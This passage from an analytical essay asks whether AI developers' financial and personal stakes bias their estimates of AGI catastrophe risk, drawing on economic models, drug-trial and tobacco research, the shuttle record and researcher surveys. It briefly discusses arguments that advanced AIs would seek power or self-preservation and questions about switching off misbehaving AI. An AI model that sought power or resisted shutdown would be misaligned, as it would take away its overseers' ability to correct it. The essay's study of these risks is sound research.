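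The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the wider problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the group will act too often, because only the member who most overrates the action has to decide in favor of it. Suppose all developers agree that nobody should build AGI unless the risk is below 10 percent. If the true risk is 20 percent, nobody should build it, but a developer whose estimate happens to fall below 10 percent will go ahead.

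| Groups able to build | Lowest estimate of the risk, on average | Chance that at least one group puts it below 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 43% |
| 20 | 5% | 89% |

So adding more careful and honest developers makes it more likely that somebody goes ahead.

The effect shrinks when the groups share their evidence and their estimates move closer together. With a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 8, the most optimistic of five groups would estimate the risk at about 15 percent. The effect also shrinks if more than one group builds, though the five most optimistic of 20 would still average about 10 percent, half the true risk. A group that knows about the curse can correct for it. If a developer learns that four equally well-informed groups considered the same project and declined, it should treat their refusals as evidence that its own risk estimate is too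 low.

The calculation also assumes that optimism about risk determines who builds, which may be the assumption that fits AI least well. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, scarce chips and unusual talent. If access to these alone determined who builds, builders would be no more optimistic than anyone else. Some founders went into the business because they were worried, as Altman's 2015 emails to Musk suggest. Someone who thinks AGI is harmless, or that nobody can control it, doesn't have that reason to start a laboratory. This kind of selection favors people who think the danger is great and that they in particular can handle it. It would bias the claim "we can manage this" much more than the claim "this is dangerous".

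### Attachment to the project and the team

Some of the pressure on a developer's judgement has little to do with money or selection. Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, drafted the list *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* in 2018 for a longer paper. He cut it because a prospective co-author thought academic AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology. Many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate, so Critch picked effects he thought had held up.

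The most relevant bias is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing plan because one has already put a lot into it. Critch cites research suggesting that software teams are especially prone to it. A team that had spent two years on a powerful system and found it hard to control might keep patching the design when it should start again. Critch also lists the illusion of control, which leads people to overrate their influence over events. Another bias on the list is optimism bias, which leads people to think that bad things are more likely to happen to their peers than to them. A developer with this bias could accept that AGI is dangerous and still expect the accident to happen at another company.

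Other items on the list are weaker. In the mere-exposure effect, people like things more the more often they encounter them. Critch suggests that developers who work with a system every day could come to think it safe, but liking a system isn't the same as judging it safe. He also says that scope insensitivity, the failure to feel much difference between a thousand deaths and a million, can produce errors in either direction. He didn't test any of these effects on AI developers. His list also leaves out how expected benefits can make a danger look smaller, an effect with its own research literature.

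Loyalty, like commitment, can change what an honest person believes. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which even a superficial connection to one side made people read ambiguous information in its favor. Colleagues at an AI company have far more in common than that, and many of them also believe they are working for the good of humanity. An employee who decides a model is unsafe may have to tell friends that two years of their work should not be released.

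### What would count against these explanations

A critic can stretch these mechanisms, like the charge of self-interest in general, to fit any reassuring statement. The critic can attribute the statement to the developer's shares if he has any, to loyalty if he has none, and to selection if he was already calm about the risks before he joined. Each mechanism therefore needs its own prediction that could turn out to be false.

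| Mechanism | What should happen if it is at work |
| --- | --- |
| Motivated reasoning | Developers and equally expert outsiders disagree far more about vague forecasts than about questions with agreed tests |
| Taking a side before reading the evidence | People who studied a safety method before joining are less impressed by it than colleagues who first met it on the job |
| Gradual drift | A new team with the same evidence, but no part in earlier releases, sets a stricter standard than the team that approved them |
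| Selection | Recruits are already more optimistic than their peers on their first day, and do not become more so |
| Commitment and loyalty | Staff rate their own company's model safer than a rival's with the same test results, even if they own no shares |

A company could easily check some of this by asking recruits for their risk estimates on their first day and again two years later. A gap between their estimates and outsiders' on the first day would point to selection, while a gap that appeared later would point to something about the job, though that could include seeing the safety measures work.

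These mechanisms don't explain every statement well. When Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, his job there, his loyalty to colleagues and his years of commitment to the project should all have discouraged him from saying so. A theory of bias has to allow for people like him, though one remark can't show that Anthropic's staff are unbiased on average.

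The loyalty prediction is useful to test because inside knowledge alone couldn't explain a positive result. Researchers could ask staff at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind which of the two companies has the safer models. If each group named its own company, at least one group would be wrong, whatever its members had seen at work.

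## Does the hope of great benefits make the danger look smaller?

A developer who expects AI to cure cancer might decide that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is worth taking. Another might decide that the chance must be lower than 10 percent. Both would go ahead, but the first has made a value judgment, which the rest of us may reject, while the second has made a factual claim that the hope of curing cancer does not support.

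### Accepting the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for the wealth AI might create. The answer depends on how much people value being alive and how quickly extra money matters less to them as they get richer. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

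In a simpler case, suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, extinction is worth zero, and AI would immediately make everyone's consumption ten times larger. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the value of a year of the richer life is more than 5, the value of a year of life now.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. A tenfold increase adds the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, which raises the value of life from 5 to 7.3. The gamble breaks even when (1 − risk) × 7.3 = 5, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 5/7.3, or about 32 percent.

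Many economists think extra money loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure how fast with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, well-being equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life today is worth 5 at c = 1, so the constant is 6. Ten times the consumption gives 6 − 0.1 = 5.9, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 5/5.9, or about 15 percent. Even infinite wealth couldn't raise the value of life above 6, so no amount of money would justify a risk above about 17 percent.

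Longer lives change the answer much more. If AI also doubled lifespans, and people valued the later years as much as the earlier ones, the 5.9 would become 11.8.

| | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of life today | 5 | 5 |
| Value with ten times the consumption | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction | 32% | 15% |
| Highest acceptable chance if lives also double in length | 66% | 58% |

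Jones's fuller model has the same pattern. If AI raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, but only 4.9 percent with risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the 4.9 percent rises to 29 percent.

The results are also very sensitive to the estimate of danger. In a version with logarithmic utility, AI brings 10 percent growth but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. The best choice in that case is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best choice is never to start. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up", and experts disagree by far more than one percentage point. A developer who wanted to go ahead could therefore justify it by slightly lowering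 their estimate of the risk.

Jones had no conflict of interest to declare, and his model still allows some very large gambles, so a willingness to accept a large risk isn't in itself a sign of bias. In the model, the user enters the chance of extinction separately from the benefits, so larger benefits don't reduce it.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his case mainly on longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette as critics of AI often do, because everyone now alive will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it today would then raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400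 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time, so waiting lowers the risk from AGI, though more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. His formula gives a best wait of about eight months, with the risk still near 19 percent at launch. After that, the ordinary deaths during further delay outweigh the added safety. In more elaborate versions, he favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully, because researchers would learn fastest from the finished system.

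The eight-month wait depends heavily on one simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same risk of dying each year, 2.5 percent, so that people have 40 years left on average. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. At that death rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years, with a risk of about 6 percent at launch. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise.

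In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted only people who already exist. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objected in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out his own concern for future generations, and that most people's preferences go well beyond their own well-being. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Others argued on the forum LessWrong that a botched launch of superintelligence could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death, and that longevity medicine could save lives with much less danger. Bostrom replied in the discussion of his paper that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

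He had also written that the analysis didn't by itself support any particular policy. But when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized the paper in *Import AI 445*, the heading ended "so we should go for it".

Bostrom assumes that the danger may be enormous and argues for accepting it. His argument may have faults, but he doesn't use the benefits to make the danger look smaller.

### Denying the risk

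Benefits can also change how dangerous a technology seems. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked just over 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a paragraph about each technology and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned the students to read that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low.

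The high-benefit paragraph on nuclear power discussed oil imports and the growing demand for electricity, but not safety. Yet students who read about high benefits gave all three technologies lower average risk ratings. A paragraph about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

The researchers think people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. They call this the affect heuristic. In a separate experiment, the tendency to rate beneficial things as safe looked stronger among students who had only about five seconds for each rating, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Developers have years to think about AI, so the effect may be weaker in them.

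The effect was far from universal, even among the students. The paragraphs changed the intended rating in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points, but reading about low benefits didn't raise it. If the same holds for AI, praising its benefits may make it seem safer, but belittling them won't make it seem more dangerous. The researchers couldn't confirm that feelings caused the effect, and perhaps many people just take "risky" to mean "bad".

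Neither experiment included AI or its developers, and nobody knows how 0.62 points on a rating scale would translate into a probability of extinction. But the mistake would be especially serious with AI, because its benefits and dangers come from the same abilities. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to pose an existential risk. A system that can design new medicines may also be able to design new pathogens. Hearing that AI will cure most diseases should therefore make people more worried, unless they also hear of some way to control it.

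### What Amodei, Altman and Andreessen argue

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what powerful AI could do if everything goes right. He thinks it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150. He also says that he and Anthropic had mostly talked about risks until then, partly because AI companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from the downsides.

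Amodei acknowledges the danger in the essay. He calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, so he sees larger benefits as a reason to work harder on safety. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. He didn't say that all of this was extinction, but if it were, the risk would be too high for the extra wealth alone to justify in the simple case above with risk aversion of 2. It would be acceptable if lives also doubled in length. His case for going ahead therefore depends much more on medical advances than on wealth, but he doesn't say in the essay what level of risk would make him stop.

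In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that one danger is smaller than some people think. Theorists have long reasoned that almost any advanced AI would seek power, whatever its goals. Amodei answered that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out to be wrong. His argument rests on his experience, not on AI's hoped-for benefits. Haggstrom replied that Amodei should explain exactly what he has seen that makes the danger smaller. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether his experience justifies his reassurance. Haggstrom also suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money.

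In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which he wrote in 2023, warned of drastic accidents but argued for accepting the risk, because AGI's upside was too great for society to stop its development forever. *The Intelligence Age* (2024) comes closer to denying the risk. In it, Altman predicted that people would fix the climate and discover all of physics, and wrote that deep learning works and "we will solve the remaining problems". He may have meant technical obstacles in general. But if he also meant safety, he was treating AI's growing power as a reason to expect that people will control it, which doesn't follow. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he again listed alignment as a problem that people had to solve first.

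The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has stakes in AI companies, denies the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is a machine and has no wants. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

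Andreessen bases his claim that AI is safe on an argument about what machines are, not on AI's benefits. But his claim about lost lives depends on that argument being right. Even if AI could end all deaths, a one-year delay would lose at most the 0.8 percent of people who die in a year. A delay that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save more people than that on average, even without counting future generations. Andreessen can ignore this comparison only because he has already put the risk at roughly zero.

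### Who bears the risk and who gets the prize

Jones and Bostrom both ask what would be best for everyone, but a developer decides what is best for one company or one career. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why someone who dreads human extinction might still knowingly risk it.

One of its examples is a person deciding whether to release the largest model yet built, which they think has a 1 percent chance of being the one that threatens humanity. Suppose they value humanity's future ten times as much as their own career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future is then as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career, so they release the model if canceling the project would set their career back by more than that. They make this choice without fooling themselves about the danger, because most of the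 harm would fall on other people, as it does when a factory owner pollutes a river.

Competition makes the choice to release a risky model even easier. If developers expect a rival to release a similar model anyway, canceling theirs would hurt their careers and barely make anyone safer. Binder (2021) adds in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish people should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, even if they value their own survival. Safer techniques may fail to reduce the overall risk because such people may respond by launching sooner.

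If risk aversion is 2, a founder who already has $20 billion gains almost nothing from being able to buy more. Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. Bostrom notes that the old, sick and poor have the most to gain from an early launch. A billionaire founder in a hurry to build AGI therefore probably wants something other than consumption, such as a place in history, money to give away or a cure for aging.

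In Bostrom's surgery analogy, everyone is a patient, including the developer, who is also the surgeon. Surgeons normally need the patient's consent, and this one earns a fortune and perhaps a Nobel Prize if the operation succeeds.

Selfishness can favor a pause in AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries and finds that even a purely selfish country does best to pause once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The same should be true of a founder who wants to stay alive. But a founder whose hopes for AI have made it look safe will feel no need to stop.

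## What evidence shows that a stake sways judgements of risk?

Students who guess at a court award or rate nuclear power have little to gain or lose from their answers. Researchers have also studied judgements with much higher stakes, comparing those of drug companies, tobacco companies and NASA with those of people who had less to gain. This comparison is much harder to make for AI, and surveys so far show almost no difference between researchers in industry and in universities.

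### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence concerns medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

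Studies sponsored by a product's maker were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in independent studies. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter during interpretation of the results.

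Weaker methods in the sponsored studies don't explain the difference. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on randomization, follow-up and reporting all their outcomes, and the sponsored ones more often properly blinded patients and doctors to who was getting which treatment. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Comparing the same drugs avoids the problem that companies may mostly fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's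 maker but in only one of three others. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the example alone is weak evidence, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 trials.

Oostrom also found that publication bias was an important part of the explanation. A company can run every trial honestly and still mislead doctors by publishing only the trials that went well. Amodei conceded something similar about Anthropic's safety reports, saying that the company still chooses what to include and omit.

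Some studies find no effect, but their results can still be consistent with Cochrane's. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* looked at 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80 percent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 with other sponsors (64 percent). The ratio of those rates is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's. With only 11 trials in the second group, the study had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

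Panels that write clinical guidelines are a closer parallel to AI experts, because they weigh evidence produced by others. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which favorable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect. If there is one, it is probably about as large as in drug trials.

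### Passive smoking

A much larger gap appeared in research on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether passive smoking harms health. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry (94 percent) concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13 percent). Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so most readers couldn't take the funding into account.

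Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, whether it was peer-reviewed, which disease it covered and when it was published. Only a tie to the tobacco industry was associated with finding no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

BMJ reported this as "88 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The odds here are the number of reviews that found no harm divided by the number that didn't. They were 29 to 2 for authors with tobacco ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, which gives a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjusting for the other factors. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm. The odds ratio is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with ties disagreed with the industry.

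Even a sevenfold difference is far larger than anything in the drug trials. One reason may be that review articles leave more room for interpretation than randomized trials do. Another is that the tobacco companies worked hard to get the answers they wanted. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to show how they did it.

The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research, for example, funded some projects after review by a scientific advisory board and others that tobacco executives approved themselves. Of the board-reviewed projects, 70 percent studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the projects approved by executives concerned second-hand smoke. A sponsor that picks its scientists and their questions this carefully can get many favorable reviews published without changing any scientist's mind.

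The companies also changed what some authors wrote. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an author who altered his conclusion about second-hand smoke after Philip Morris became involved. In another case Bero describes, an industry consultant published a Japanese study that left out some of the data. One of the original investigators had kept the full set, and the conclusion changed when he used all of it.

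The 94 percent figure therefore reflects a mix of honest opinion, careful recruitment and deceit in unknown proportions, so it would be a poor guide to how much a shareholding alone affects an honest researcher.

### The space shuttle

The space shuttle is the best parallel to AI in one respect, because people inside one program estimated the chance of a disaster in numbers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

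Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail on a mission.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
| --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Ignorance could explain the managers' figure, but it explains Rocketdyne's less convincingly. Its engineers had built the engines and presumably knew them as well as anyone, yet their estimate was about 30 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall. But the Marshall engineers also worked for NASA, and their jobs depended on the shuttle. They still gave a sober figure, so a stake doesn't always produce optimism.

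Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate and didn't decide between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. His evidence came from documents and interviews, some of them informal, and he couldn't compare people who knew the same things but had different stakes.

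He did have the records of how NASA certified the engines, and they show NASA loosening its standards step by step. The original rule was to approve an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. This was the practice of the Federal Aviation Administration, which counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Blades in one of the pumps began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made that time the limit, which removed the safety margin. It then argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke right through, and by that definition no engine had failed.

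"Moral seduction" was a hypothesis about how such concessions might build up among Arthur Andersen's auditors. In this case, Feynman could trace the concessions in the paperwork.

Standards didn't slip everywhere at NASA. Feynman found no sign of a decline in the work on the shuttle's flight software, although the team faced constant requests for changes. An independent group tested the software, took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and treated any error it found as very serious. However, he noted that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

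The space shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, and 39 percent if it had been 1 in 100.

### What carries over to AI

Like drug companies, AI developers run many of the tests of their own products and decide which results to publish. Like tobacco companies, they can pay for outside research. They also write many of their own rules for releasing a model, as NASA did for its engines. Each release that passes without a disaster can then become an argument for the next one. Feynman compared NASA's version of that argument to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

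The shuttle flew 135 times, and its record eventually showed that the engineers were roughly right. Estimates of AGI risk can't be checked against a similar record, and a bad enough result on the first attempt would leave nobody to correct them. If developers put the risk at 2 percent and outsiders put it at 20 percent, the gap alone doesn't show which group is biased.

Tobacco companies could gain only by calling smoke harmless, whereas AI companies may gain either by calling their products safe or by sounding alarmed. Researchers who study AI companies should therefore check whether they overstate risks as well as whether they understate them.

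Some of the medical methods would work for AI even without a known outcome. Oostrom's comparison requires only the same product and two kinds of tester, so researchers could compare what developers and outsiders report when they run the same safety test on the same model. They could also copy Cochrane's check on whether conclusions match results, by asking readers who don't know who wrote a safety report to judge whether its conclusion follows from its data. Researchers could then see whether the conclusions in company reports are less well supported than those in other reports.

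### What surveys of AI researchers show

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and grouped them by the kind of work they do. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

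At first sight this supports the charge against developers, because people in industry were the most dismissive of the danger. But the gap between industry and academics is only 0.30 points, and the groups are small. Field's published percentages fit about 14 people in industry and 57 academics. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error of the gap is

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.36.

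The gap is smaller than its standard error. If the two groups held the same views on average, a gap at least this large would appear in about 40 percent of such surveys. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.30, a researcher would need about 250 people in each group.

Other statements in the same survey point the opposite way.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers | More worried, industry or academics |
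| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 | Academics |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 | Academics |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 | Academics |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 | Industry |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 | Industry |
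| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 | Industry |

People in industry and academics were practically tied on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The widest gap between the two groups in the table is on whether safety work wastes time, with people in industry more inclined to defend safety work. Each of these gaps is less than twice its standard error. A critic could make industry look complacent by quoting only the first row, and a company could make it look more conscientious than academia by quoting only the last.

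The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be luck. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than academics, a difference of nearly four standard errors even with only seven or eight safety researchers. The cause is much less clear, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into safety research, and once there, they have a stake in the field's success, as Yampolskiy acknowledged of himself.

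Field also recruited the two groups differently. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. About 10 percent of the people he emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to.

A far larger survey found no gap between academia and industry, though it asked a less precise question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam, who did most of the hand-sorting of the answers, reports that about 3 percent named a threat to human existence and that the proportion was consistent across both groups. Another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often.

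This makes it less likely that industry researchers as a whole are avoiding a fear that academics express freely. But people's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think a risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. A stake could halve everyone's estimates in industry and barely change their answers about what worries them most.

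Field cites an AI Impacts survey of conference authors in which roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. The survey has thousands of respondents, enough for a meaningful comparison by employer, but the overall figure doesn't show whether a stake affects their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which began questioning a standing panel of AI experts in 2025, reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Most of those forecasts were about how fast AI would advance and spread, not how dangerous it would be.

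"Industry" is also a broad category in these surveys. It can include a data scientist at an insurance company with no larger stake in AGI than a professor. The charge of bias is about people at a few frontier developers, some of whom own millions of dollars in shares. If those people are heavily biased but make up a twentieth of the industry group, they will barely change the group's average.

### Company money in universities

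Academics aren't a clean comparison group either, because many of them take money from the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. They found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies.

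That shows how widespread the opportunity for influence is. But unlike Barnes and Bero, the Abdallas didn't test whether people who took the money reached different conclusions about risk from those who didn't.

The funding also makes any effect harder to see in a survey. Suppose a company salary or grant makes people agree 0.6 points more strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, and half of academics receive such grants. The average academic's answer would then rise by 0.3 points, so a survey would find a gap of only 0.3 between industry and academia, half the true effect.

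Researchers could repeat Barnes and Bero's count for AI by collecting review articles on catastrophic risk, recording who paid for each and having people classify the conclusions without knowing the funder. A fair version would also record grants from philanthropists who worry about AI, since their money might bias the conclusions in the opposite direction.

### Separating the stake from everything else

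Even if a large survey found that staff at frontier developers thought AI was safer than professors did, the staff's shares in those companies might not be the reason. The gap could equally well arise because people who already think AI is safe are more likely to work there, or because staff have inside knowledge or know different arguments.

Field's survey has some evidence that familiarity with the arguments is related to how people judge AI risk. One such argument is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than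 their supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worry may also lead people to read about the subject in the first place. In his survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show that reading had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments.

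Following the same people over time would provide better evidence. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 68 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The team used public sources to find out where respondents worked, and some of the people they contacted had already taken part in a similar survey in 2016. A panel like this could show whether researchers become less worried after they move from a university to a developer, but not whether they were reassured by owning shares or by what they learned there.

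The timing of share grants could help separate the effect of a stake from those of selection and expertise. If a developer gives two engineers $1 million of shares each, one a month before a funding round triples the share price and the other a month after, the first engineer ends up with three times as many shares. The two joined at nearly the same time, do the same work and see the same test results, so neither selection nor expertise should differ much between them.

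An outside group could run an anonymous survey of several hundred employees at each of the big developers, asking how dangerous they think AGI is and how many shares they own. If those with more shares gave lower estimates of the danger, that would be good evidence that money makes people play it down, while higher estimates would support the charge that money makes people exaggerate it. If the estimates were the same, the size of a holding probably doesn't matter much, although owning any shares might. The group could also compare these answers with those of outside evaluators who see the same evidence but own no shares.

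The questions should include some whose answers can later be checked, such as whether outsiders will get past a new model's safeguards within six months. Researchers could then see which group had been too optimistic, just as the shuttle's later flights showed that NASA's managers had been.

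## What have AI companies promised about safety, and how have the promises fared?

People can check whether an AI company published a report when it said it would, or stopped when its own rules required it to, even though they can't yet check its forecast that safety measures will keep AGI under control. If a company drops its promises once they become expensive, people have some reason to discount its forecasts too. But the company may have dropped them because it learned something, so the reason it gave also matters.

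### OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that a new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI's 20 percent promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied to the computing power the company had in mid-2023, not to what it acquired later. If the company's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 5 percent of its total over the four years.

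The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never got the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That may have been sensible, since safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence the training. But it doesn't explain why the team was short of chips while it existed. A likelier reason is that ChatGPT's success had made chips scarce, and any chip the team used couldn't serve customers or train the next model.

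The four years end in July 2027. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution", and OpenAI repeated the remark in a policy statement. He doesn't seem to expect alignment to be solved by the deadline.

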